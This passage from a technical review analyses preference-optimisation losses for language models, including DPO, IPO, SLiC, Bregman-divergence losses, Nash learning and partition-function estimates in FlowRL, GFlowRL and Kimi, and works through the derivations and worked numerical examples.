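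Write $y_w$ for the answer that the judge preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this label is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The older recipe fits a reward model by making the labels as likely as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Because $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, the reward difference equals the target policy's difference in implicit reward, $\beta\ell_{\pi^*}(y_w)-\beta\ell_{\pi^*}(y_l)$. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this into the loss and put the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$:

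$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\beta\ell_\pi(y_w)-\beta\ell_\pi(y_l)$$

So DPO's loss is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward as the model. The difference $\Delta$ is the margin of the pair. The gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

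The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, rises to 0.98 if the policy misorders a pair badly ($\Delta=-4$), and falls to 0.007 at a margin of $\Delta=5$, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still gets wrong. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, removing the weight could make the model degenerate. The log-probability of the rejected answer has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep falling by pushing it down. Even with the weight, the margin can grow while both answers become less likely.

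DPO did well in its first experiments, in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In the summarisation experiments of *Beyond RLHF*, however, DPO did far worse than standard RLHF.

### What the logistic function hides

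Reward differences of 5 and 10 give preference probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.99995, so the worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons at a difference of 5 and about once in 22,000 at 10. If 100 people compared the same two answers, they would all agree about half the time at a difference of 5 and nearly always at 10. At a difference of 5, it would take about 450 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing the worse answer win at least once.

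The two cases can have very different target policies. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference policy makes the worse answer 1,000 times as likely as the better one. With a reward difference of 5, the target policy still makes the worse answer about 7 times as likely. With a difference of 10, it makes the better answer 22 times as likely.

Moderate reward differences are easier to measure. In the running example, we could use 100 labels comparing C with A to estimate the reward difference of 1.504 with a standard error of about 0.26. But preference datasets usually have only one label per pair.

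DPO learns the wrong margin when a pair has only one label. Suppose C always beats A in the data. The loss on this pair is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the learned margin. The loss is 0.693 at the start, 0.201 at the true difference of 1.504 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. If C instead wins 81.8% of the labels, the derivative of the average loss is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.818$, and the labels that favour A stop the margin from growing past 1.504.

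The margin grows slowly under plain gradient descent because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. If each step moves the margin in proportion to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, reaching 10 takes about 4,400 times as long as reaching 1.504. Early stopping therefore works as a safeguard, but less well with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients.

### IPO

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty becomes useless when every label for a pair favours the same answer. The data then imply an infinite reward difference, so the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. A few extra labels don't solve this, since three labels comparing C and A would all favour C 55% of the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older method of fitting a reward model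 first suffers less, because a regularised reward model keeps its rewards finite.

Their general objective replaces the reward with a function $\Psi$ of the preference probability:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the training completions come from. If $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, $\Psi$ returns the reward difference, and the solution is $\pi^*$. This $\Psi$ has no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts nearly six times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

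Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead. The reward of a completion is then $p(y\succ\mu)$, its probability of beating a random completion from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1. This changes the target policy to

$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, A, B and C win 38.6%, 54.5% and 71.7% of the time against completions sampled from the reference policy. At $\beta=1$, IPO's target gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25, whereas $\pi^*$ gives 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Most of this gap comes from a difference in scale. At $\beta=0.22$, IPO's target is almost the same as $\pi^*$ at $\beta=1$, because $\sigma$ is close to a straight line for small reward differences.

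To train on labels, Azar and colleagues subtract one completion's equation from another's, as DPO does. At IPO's target, the margin between two completions equals the difference between their win rates. Nobody knows the win rates, but if both completions are independent draws from $\mu$, one can replace that difference with the label (1 if the first completion won, 0 if it lost), and the expected squared loss changes only by a constant. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order:

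$$(\Delta-1)^2+\Delta^2=2\left(\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac12$$

Minimising this loss moves every margin towards 0.5. Conflicting labels average out, so a pair on which C wins 81.8% of the time would settle at a margin of 0.318 on its own. If C always wins, the margin stops at 0.5 instead of growing forever, and $\beta$ again controls the distance from the reference policy.

Because of the cap, IPO barely distinguishes between large reward differences, even with unlimited labels. Differences of 5 and 10, for example, lead to margins of 0.4933 and 0.49995 on such a pair.

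Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one test with three answers, each pair had one label, and all the labels were consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all its probability on the top-ranked answer at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

Their test with four answers is less convincing. One answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. Another beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO favours the first and DPO the second. However, setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

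$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big]=p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$$

so the fitted rewards reproduce each answer's average win rate and rank the answers in the same order as IPO does. The first answer's average is 69% and the second's is 50%, counting an answer against itself as a draw. With enough evenly sampled labels, DPO would favour the first answer too. Uneven sampling or unfinished training probably explains the reported result.

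### Three losses on one margin

DPO and IPO both apply a function to the same margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that this is ordinary binary classification, in which the task is to predict which answer won, and that any convex loss from that field gives a preference loss if it slopes downwards at zero. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, known from support vector machines, gives SLiC. (The original SLiC also has a supervised fine-tuning term.)

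In the table, the push is how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. A negative push shrinks the margin. The last three columns show where the margin settles if judges compare one pair many times and the better answer wins the given share of the comparisons. Tang and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1 instead of ½, which amounts to doubling $\beta$.

| | Loss | Push at −4 | Push at 0 | Push at 4 | 51% wins | 81.8% wins | 100% wins |
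|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.50 | ∞ |
| IPO | $(\Delta-1)^2$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\Delta)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Only the logistic loss recovers the true reward difference of 1.504. The hinge loss gives the same margin to a bare majority as to a clear preference, so it discards the size of the difference even when the labels contain that information.

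Near the start of training, the smooth losses behave alike. Expanding a loss $f$ around a margin of $\Delta = 0$ gives a term in $\Delta$, which favours the preferred answers, and a term in $\Delta^2$, which keeps the policy near the reference. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ measures the relative strength of the second term. It is ½ for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs a larger $\beta$ to keep the policy equally close to the reference. The $\Delta^2$ term applies to completions in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty applies to completions the policy currently generates. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs, the two were closely related while the policy was near the reference but diverged once it had moved far away.

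The losses were compared by training with each one at many values of $\beta$, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for preferences. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curves looked similar across losses, peaking at similar win rates and KL divergences, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others.

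A comparison at one shared $\beta$ can therefore mislead, which may explain part of EXO's large lead over DPO on summaries.

### Bregman preference optimisation

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, look for a family of losses that all keep $\pi^*$ as their solution. They start from the ratio between the target's probabilities for two completions:

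$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For C and A this is $0.4\times4.5=1.8$, which matches $0.45/0.25$. The calculation uses neither $Z$ nor a reward, and the ratios for all pairs determine the policy.

The quantity to match is $R^*=p(y_l\succ y_w)/p(y_w\succ y_l)$, the odds of an upset, and the policy's version of it is $R=e^{-\Delta}$. For C over A, $R^*$ is 0.222, and $R$ starts at 1. Take any strictly convex function $h$. The Bregman divergence

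$$h(R^*)-h(R)-h'(R)\,(R^*-R)$$

is the gap between $h$ at the true odds and the tangent line drawn at the policy's odds. It is zero only when the two are equal.

A single label does not reveal $R^*$, but $R^*$ enters the part that depends on the policy only as a factor. Multiplying the probability of a label by $R^*$ gives the probability of the opposite label, so one can average that term over pairs with the winner and loser swapped, which turns $R$ into $1/R$. The resulting loss needs only labels:

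$$\mathcal{L}_h=\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R)R-h(R)-h'(1/R)\big]$$

One choice of $h$ gives DPO. Kim and colleagues prefer another, the scaled Basu's power divergence, whose gradient with respect to the margin $\Delta$ has magnitude $\frac14\big(e^{-(\lambda+1)\Delta}+e^{\lambda\Delta}\big)$. At the start of training, when $\Delta=0$, this is 0.5, the same as DPO's.

With C winning 81.8% of the labels, every member of the family reaches a margin of 1.504, as the theory predicts. But if all the labels favor the same response, the push grows with the margin for any $\lambda$ above zero. At $\lambda=0.5$ and a margin of 4 it is 1.85, about 100 times DPO's, and the loss has no lower bound. The solution is therefore guaranteed to be $\pi^*$ only if the labels include upsets in the right proportion, and with one label per pair this loss does even less than DPO to limit the margin. Kim and colleagues consider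 the extra weight on confident pairs an advantage, and report that larger margins were associated with better results up to a point.

They criticise f-PO because no version of it has both the right solution and a simple loss. The full version needs a reward model and several samples to estimate the partition function, and the version for labelled pairs no longer leads to $\pi^*$. They are right about the pairwise version, as EXO's dependence on its smoothing constant shows. Their experiments use only this version, so they don't test f-PO at its best. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B on the dialogue dataset HH, with GPT-4 as judge. Entropy measures variety, and the fine-tuned starting model had an entropy of 3.51.

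| | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-PO with EXO's divergence | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| f-PO with Jensen–Shannon divergence | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| Bregman, scaled Basu's power | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

The win rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a margin of error of around 7 points. The gain in variety over f-PO looks more reliable than the lead in win rate. The table also casts doubt on EXO's 15-point lead over DPO in Ji and colleagues' tests on this dataset. EXO does about as well here as it did in those tests, but DPO now roughly matches it.

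On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Bregman loss scored 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 53.7% for SimPO. The Bregman run used SimPO's length-normalised margin, so its target is not $\pi^*$. Kim and colleagues also list older results for the same model. DPO's 48.2% and IPO's 46.8% fit Tang and colleagues' finding, but SLiC scored only 33.9%.

### When two losses are the same

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes Opal, a procedure for detecting duplicate losses. Opal breaks a loss into a score for each answer, a weight for each pair and a function applied to the margin, then reduces these to a standard form. This works if margins are differences of scores, all pairs for a prompt have the same weight, and the function is strictly monotone. Otherwise, Opal returns a counterexample.

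Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten methods, including DPO itself, have DPO's form, while IPO has a different one. The clearest counterexample concerns GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers. If a group consists of two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their scaled rewards differ by 2.0. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 to the group reduces that difference to about 0.9.

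Gaikwad uses a weak definition of "the same", which requires two losses to agree on which answer is better but allows their gradients to differ. DPO and cDPO count as duplicates, although on one-sided labels DPO's margin grows without bound and cDPO's stops at a finite value. The classification also has some problems. Three of the eight methods listed as irreducible don't use pairs of whole answers, and IPO passes the test for monotone functions even though its squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises.

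### Preferences that no reward explains

All this assumes that some reward underlies people's choices, which can be false even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses such a cycle to show that pooled data can violate the Bradley–Terry model.

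Language models often stand in for human judges, but their preferences are no more orderly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition weaker than the Bradley–Terry model: if C usually beats B and B usually beats A, then C should beat A at least as often as either of those happens. Every model tested violated this condition on every dataset, by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain.

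DPO can be defended as no worse than the older method of training a reward model and then a policy. Azar and colleagues prove that the two have the same solution even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Those rewards reproduce each answer's average win rate. In the cycle, if all three answers are equally common in the data, each wins half its comparisons, so the rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference. That is a reasonable outcome, but it depends on the data. If B makes up half the completions and A and C a quarter each, A gets the highest reward because it beats B, its most common opponent.

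A more ambitious reply is to drop the single reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models that give each answer a list of numbers instead of one score, which lets them represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback then treats training as a game between two policies. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) formulates it, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\;y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big]$$

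The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the approaches when users have different preferences. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies utility differences by a factor $\kappa$. With large $\kappa$ and unlimited data, Nash learning falls short of the best achievable average utility by a factor of about $\kappa/2$ in the worst case, and no method can guarantee better from one comparison per user. For DPO and the older recipe, the worst-case factor is at least about $\kappa$, and it can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when the policy must stay near the reference. These proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim in Opal that Nash-MD, an algorithm for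 Nash learning, has the same objective as DPO.

However, Nash learning doesn't recover the information about preference strength lost through $\sigma$. Let $\kappa=10$, and suppose 60% of users give A a utility of 0.2 and B zero, while the other 40% give B a utility of 1 and A zero. B's average utility is 0.40, and A's is 0.12. But A wins 53% of the pooled comparisons, because the minority's strong preference produces hardly more wins for B than a moderate one would. DPO and Nash learning therefore both favour A. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal which types of annotator are in the data, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

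## How accurate the partition function has to be

A pointwise loss needs a value for $\beta\log Z(x)$ on every prompt, and researchers disagree about how accurate it has to be. Matrenok and colleagues consider it hopeless to estimate from samples, so they change the reward instead. The Kimi developers used the average reward, which is too low unless all the rewards are equal, and their training worked well. These positions are compatible because an error in the constant matters much more when the completions come from a fixed dataset than when the policy being trained has just written them.

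### Why sampling estimates it badly

Rare high rewards can dominate $Z$ because it is an average of exponentials. Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If we average the exponentials of $n$ samples, the variance of the estimate $\hat Z$ relative to $Z^2$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)}{Z^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left(e^{s^2/\beta^2}-1\right)$$

Matrenok and colleagues set $s=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ and conclude that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. The formula gives a larger number, because it takes $e^{100}\approx2.7\times10^{43}$ samples just to reduce the standard error to the size of $Z$.

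The number is so large because very rare completions contribute much of the sum. Weighting a normal distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ shifts it up by $s^2/\beta$, which is 10 here. Half of $Z$ therefore comes from completions that score more than ten standard deviations above the average, and only about one completion in $10^{23}$ scores that high.

With ten samples, most of the estimate's error is bias. If the average reward is 0, the true $\beta\log Z$ is 5, but the estimate is typically about 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, because it depends almost entirely on the highest of the ten rewards. Matrenok and colleagues' formula for the noise in $\beta\log\hat Z$ would give a standard deviation of about $10^{20}$. They state in their appendix that the formula holds only for $n$ far above $e^{s^2/\beta^2}$, yet they appear to use it there in a comparison with $n=10$.

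The assumption of a normal distribution also matters a lot. It implies that the reference policy sometimes writes answers ten standard deviations better than its average, but the highest real rewards are probably much lower. If no reward is more than four standard deviations above average, the relative variance for one sample falls from $10^{43}$ to about 18,000. Estimating $Z$ with a 10% error would then take 1.8 million samples, still far too many for every prompt.

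$Z$ is much easier to estimate when the reward is an automatic check with a yes-or-no result. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, then $Z=1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, so only $p$ has to be estimated. At small $\beta$, the relative variance for one sample is about $(1-p)/p$, which is 9 at a success rate of 0.1. Estimation is difficult for prompts the model almost never solves. At a success rate of 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer, and the estimate of $Z$ is then 1 for any $\beta$.

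The loss uses $\beta\log Z$ rather than $Z$, which reduces the effect of errors in estimating $Z$. The value of $\beta\log Z$ always lies between the average reward and the highest possible reward, so even a crude guess is close on a prompt where all answers have similar rewards.

### What an error in the constant does

Let $c$ be the number a method uses for $\beta\log Z(x)$, and let $e(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)$ be the residual, as before. If the completions come from a distribution $\mu$, the gradient of the squared loss is

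$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(e(y)-c)^2\big]=-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(e(y)-c)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The constant contributes $2\beta c\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero when $\mu$ is the current policy, so a bad value only adds noise.

The least noisy value of $c$ changes during training. In the running example, the untrained model's average reward is less noisy than the exact $\beta\log Z$ at the start but noisier at the end. We can measure the noise roughly by the average of $(e(y)-c)^2$ over the policy's own samples. For the untrained model, this is 0.338 if $c$ is the average reward, 0.372 if $c$ is the exact $\beta\log Z$, and 25.3 if $c$ is 5 above the average reward. At the target policy, it is zero if $c$ is the exact $\beta\log Z$ and 0.034 if $c$ is the untrained model's average reward.

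With a fixed dataset, suppose $c=\beta\log Z(x)+\delta$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}}(\pi)-2\beta\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}}$ is the loss with the correct value. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is supervised fine-tuning on the dataset. A constant that is too low therefore adds some supervised fine-tuning to the loss, and one that is too high pushes the policy away from the data. The table shows the policies that minimise the loss in the running example when the data come from the reference policy.

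| Constant used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Average reward (0.184 too low) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Here the data resemble the reference policy, so a low constant limits how much the model improves. If the answers came from a stronger model, the same error would pull the policy towards better answers and could raise benchmark scores. This may be one reason UNA, which uses a constant of zero, did well.

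Much reinforcement learning falls between these two cases. To save time, developers generate a large batch of answers and then make several updates on it, so every update after the first uses samples from a slightly older policy. Weighting each sample by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ makes the constant cancel again on average, except where clipping limits the weights. Zhu and colleagues use such weights in FlowRL.

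Dividing log-ratios by length, as FlowRL does, also breaks the cancellation. Each completion's gradient is then scaled by $1/|y|$, so the constant contributes a multiple of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi/|y|]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[1/|y|]$, which is generally not zero. A constant that is too high therefore pushes the policy towards longer answers even when every sample is on-policy.

### Random numbers in place of a learned constant

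FlowRL learns $\log Z$ with a small network that trains alongside the language model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that a network with random initial weights cannot learn this quantity in the few hundred updates of a typical run. To test this, they replaced the network's output at every step with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the learned values. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B and measured its accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

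The average was 36.19% with random numbers and about 35.6% with the learned network (the paper gives both 35.61% and 35.63%). The learned network was clearly not essential, but the test could easily miss a modest effect, since the random version scored 8 points higher on one benchmark and 5 points lower on another.

This result fits the on-policy argument, but the test was also milder than it sounds, because FlowRL centres the rewards within each group of answers and multiplies them by 15, so random numbers of around 1 add little noise. The learned values were also not close to the true $\log Z$. If half the answers to a prompt are right, their normalised rewards are $+1$ and $-1$, and $\log Z$ for the scaled rewards is 14.3.

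A more likely explanation for the learned values is that dividing by length keeps the log-ratio term small, so the best-fitting constant is close to the average scaled reward, which centring has already set to zero. In effect, FlowRL was using the average reward. Random numbers of around 15 would have been a harder test.

Liu and colleagues also attribute unstable training to the network. In the public log of a FlowRL run, they found 55 gradient explosions (gradient norms of at least one million) in 421 steps. The average norm for GRPO was 0.24. Their comparison of gradient norms leaves out the version with random numbers, which would have helped show whether the network was the cause. Despite the explosions, FlowRL scored 3 points higher than GRPO on the mathematics benchmarks.

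Their own method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with an average over the group of $G$ answers that training already samples for each prompt:

$$\log\hat Z(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}-\ell_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(y_i)\right)$$

This is the mean residual divided by $\beta$, the same constant that results from matching all the reward differences in a group. It starts at the average scaled reward and reaches $\log Z$ at the target policy, so it stays close to the value that gives the least noise throughout training. Liu and colleagues treat it as fixed when computing the gradient.

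GFlowRL reached 40.9% on the six benchmarks. It also trained stably in settings where FlowRL failed to converge. One was training a model to find prompts that make other models misbehave, where the reward is noisy. The others were training mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 235 billion parameters, which use only part of their weights for each token. On the larger model, GFlowRL raised the average mathematics score from 81.3% to 83.4%, while GRPO raised it to 82.4%.

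The new estimate does not account for all of these gains. GFlowRL also clips large errors, and without clipping its score on the six benchmarks fell to 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL. Liu and colleagues report that an older loss, which minimises the variance of the residuals within each group, barely improved on the untrained model. Yet on a fresh batch, that loss has the same gradient as GFlowRL's loss without clipping and its other adjustments. The adjustments therefore seem to matter at least as much as the estimate of $Z$.

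The formula as printed is also inconsistent, because the average uses full log-ratios while the loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. As the policy moves away from the reference, the estimate drifts from the mean of the quantities it should centre, and clipping may be hiding this error.

GFlowRL's target also differs from the usual $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that if all answers have $L$ tokens, dividing by length changes the target in the same way as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/L$. They multiply rewards by 8 (a $\beta$ of 0.125), so for answers of 1,000 tokens the target is the policy for $\beta=0.000125$. That is close to pure reward maximisation, although they present the method as an alternative to it.

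### The mean reward in place of the constant

Kimi K1.5 and K2 are language models from Moonshot AI. In each round of their reinforcement learning, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates a batch of answers and also serves as the reference. Minimising the pointwise loss on that batch gives the next policy. The loss uses the average reward $\bar r$ of the answers to each prompt in place of $\beta\log Z$.

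Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out where this loss leads if training finds its exact minimum with unlimited samples from $\pi_t$. The probabilities must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier for this constraint gives the condition

$$r(x,y)-\bar r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\kappa\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

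with the same $\kappa$ for every completion. UNA's solution in the running example satisfies the same kind of condition, with zero in place of $\bar r$. With the exact constant, $\kappa$ would be zero and the solution would be the target policy. Because the average reward is too low, $\kappa$ is positive, and the right side is largest for the completions whose probability rises most.

Xu and colleagues show that the same policy maximises a familiar objective with one extra penalty:

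$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

When we differentiate the objective with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$, the $\chi^2$ term produces the extra $\kappa\,\pi/\pi_t$ in the condition above. Because this penalty squares the probability ratio, it discourages large increases in probability much more strongly than the KL penalty does.

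In the running example, $\kappa$ is 0.137, and C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41 instead of 0.45. If each round's result becomes the next round's reference, C reaches 0.64 after the second round and 0.82 after the third, compared with 0.70 and 0.86 with the exact constant. So with fresh samples in every round, the wrong constant mainly slows progress.

The difference is far larger when rewards are 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is small. Suppose 10% of the current policy's answers are right and $\beta=0.02$. The table shows how solving one round exactly changes the probability of each answer.

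| | Exact constant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, multiplied by | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Wrong answers, multiplied by | $2\times10^{-21}$ | 0.007 |

For small $\beta$ and success rate $p$, the factor for wrong answers is about $\frac{1}{p}e^{-1/\beta}$ with the exact constant and $e^{-p/\beta}$ with the average reward. The second approximation holds only when $p is several times $\beta$. For example, at a success rate of 0.01 it gives 0.61, while solving the condition numerically gives 0.43.

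As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\kappa$ approaches $p(1-p)$, so the $\chi^2$ penalty remains even when the KL penalty disappears. Xu and colleagues describe its effect as strongest when the success rate $p$ is low, even though $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$. This is because moving all the probability to right answers requires a larger ratio when they are rare. The penalty for this move is $(1-p)^2/2$, which is 0.41 at a success rate of 0.1 and 0.13 at 0.5.

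### Why the exact constant can train worse

Xu and colleagues compared the average reward with a direct estimate of $Z$ on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates on each batch. Training was stable with the average reward, but with the estimate of $Z$ it was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger $\beta$. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at the best $\beta$ they tried. GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed for stability.

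| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Average-reward loss | 19.6% | 44.0% |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5% | – |

The on-policy run generated new answers for every update, which made it about 4.5 times slower per token than the average-reward loss. Small differences in the table mean little, because each competition has only 30 problems. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average-reward loss scored 19.6% at two values of $\beta$ but 17.6% at a value between them.

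One reason for the instability is that a few samples give a poor estimate of $Z$ when right answers are rare. Xu and colleagues show that the estimate needs at least about $1/p$ samples. They compute the constant for each of 16 answers from the other 15, so that an answer does not influence its own target. If one of the 16 is right and $\beta=0.02$, the right answer has a target log-ratio of 50 whether they use the estimate of $Z$ or the average reward. Each wrong answer has a target of −47.3 with the estimate of $Z$ and −3.3 with the average reward.

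The targets for the average reward sum to zero, so at the first update the upward and downward pushes balance. The targets for the estimate of $Z$ sum to −659, which strongly pushes the policy to make the sampled answers less likely overall. This push would cancel if averaged over many fresh batches, but here the policy makes 16 updates on the same batch.

Even the exact $Z$ would be a noisy choice at the start. At a success rate of 0.1, the average of $(r-c)^2$ is 0.09 when $c$ is the average reward and 0.82 when $c$ is the exact constant. Nearly all of the 0.82 comes from wrong answers, which make up 90% of the batch.

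Xu and colleagues attribute the stability to the $\chi^2$ penalty. As their theory predicts, they found that the average-reward loss reduced the probabilities of individual answers less than the other version did. But the theory describes the minimum of the loss, and 16 small updates may not come close to it. The balance between the pushes up and down on these probabilities would have the same effect, even far from the minimum.

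### Fixed datasets

GFlowRL and the Kimi loss both use newly sampled answers throughout training, so their success doesn't show that a poor estimate of the partition function is good enough for training on a fixed dataset. In Richemond and colleagues' offline experiments, using one shared value for all prompts in a batch lowered DRO's win rate by 4.5 points, which suggests that accuracy matters more in that setting.

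Pairwise losses do not always avoid the problem on fixed data either. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares individual tokens from two answers. The tokens follow different text, so their partition functions do not cancel. A learned estimate and a substitute based on the KL divergence gave nearly equal average scores on Llama 3 8B, 70.4 and 70.5. Neither was a deliberately bad constant, so these scores do not show whether a poor estimate would do worse.

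For a fixed dataset with a continuous reward, QRPO's quantiles are easier to estimate than $Z$. The standard error of a quantile $q$ estimated from $n$ reference completions is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With ten completions, this is at most 0.16, about half the standard deviation of the quantile rewards. In the example with normally distributed rewards, the estimate of $\beta\log Z$ from ten completions is too low by 3.7 standard deviations of the reward.

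## What a comparison of two completions leaves undetermined

Subtracting one completion's equation from another's removes the partition function, but also all information about the level of the two implicit rewards. Suppose the dataset in the running example compares only C and A. At the target policy, C's implicit reward is 1.504 above A's, which makes C 1.8 times as likely as A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.86 and 0.09 meets this condition exactly, even though A has fallen from 0.50 and C from 0.20. The probability they lost has gone to B, which appears in no comparison.

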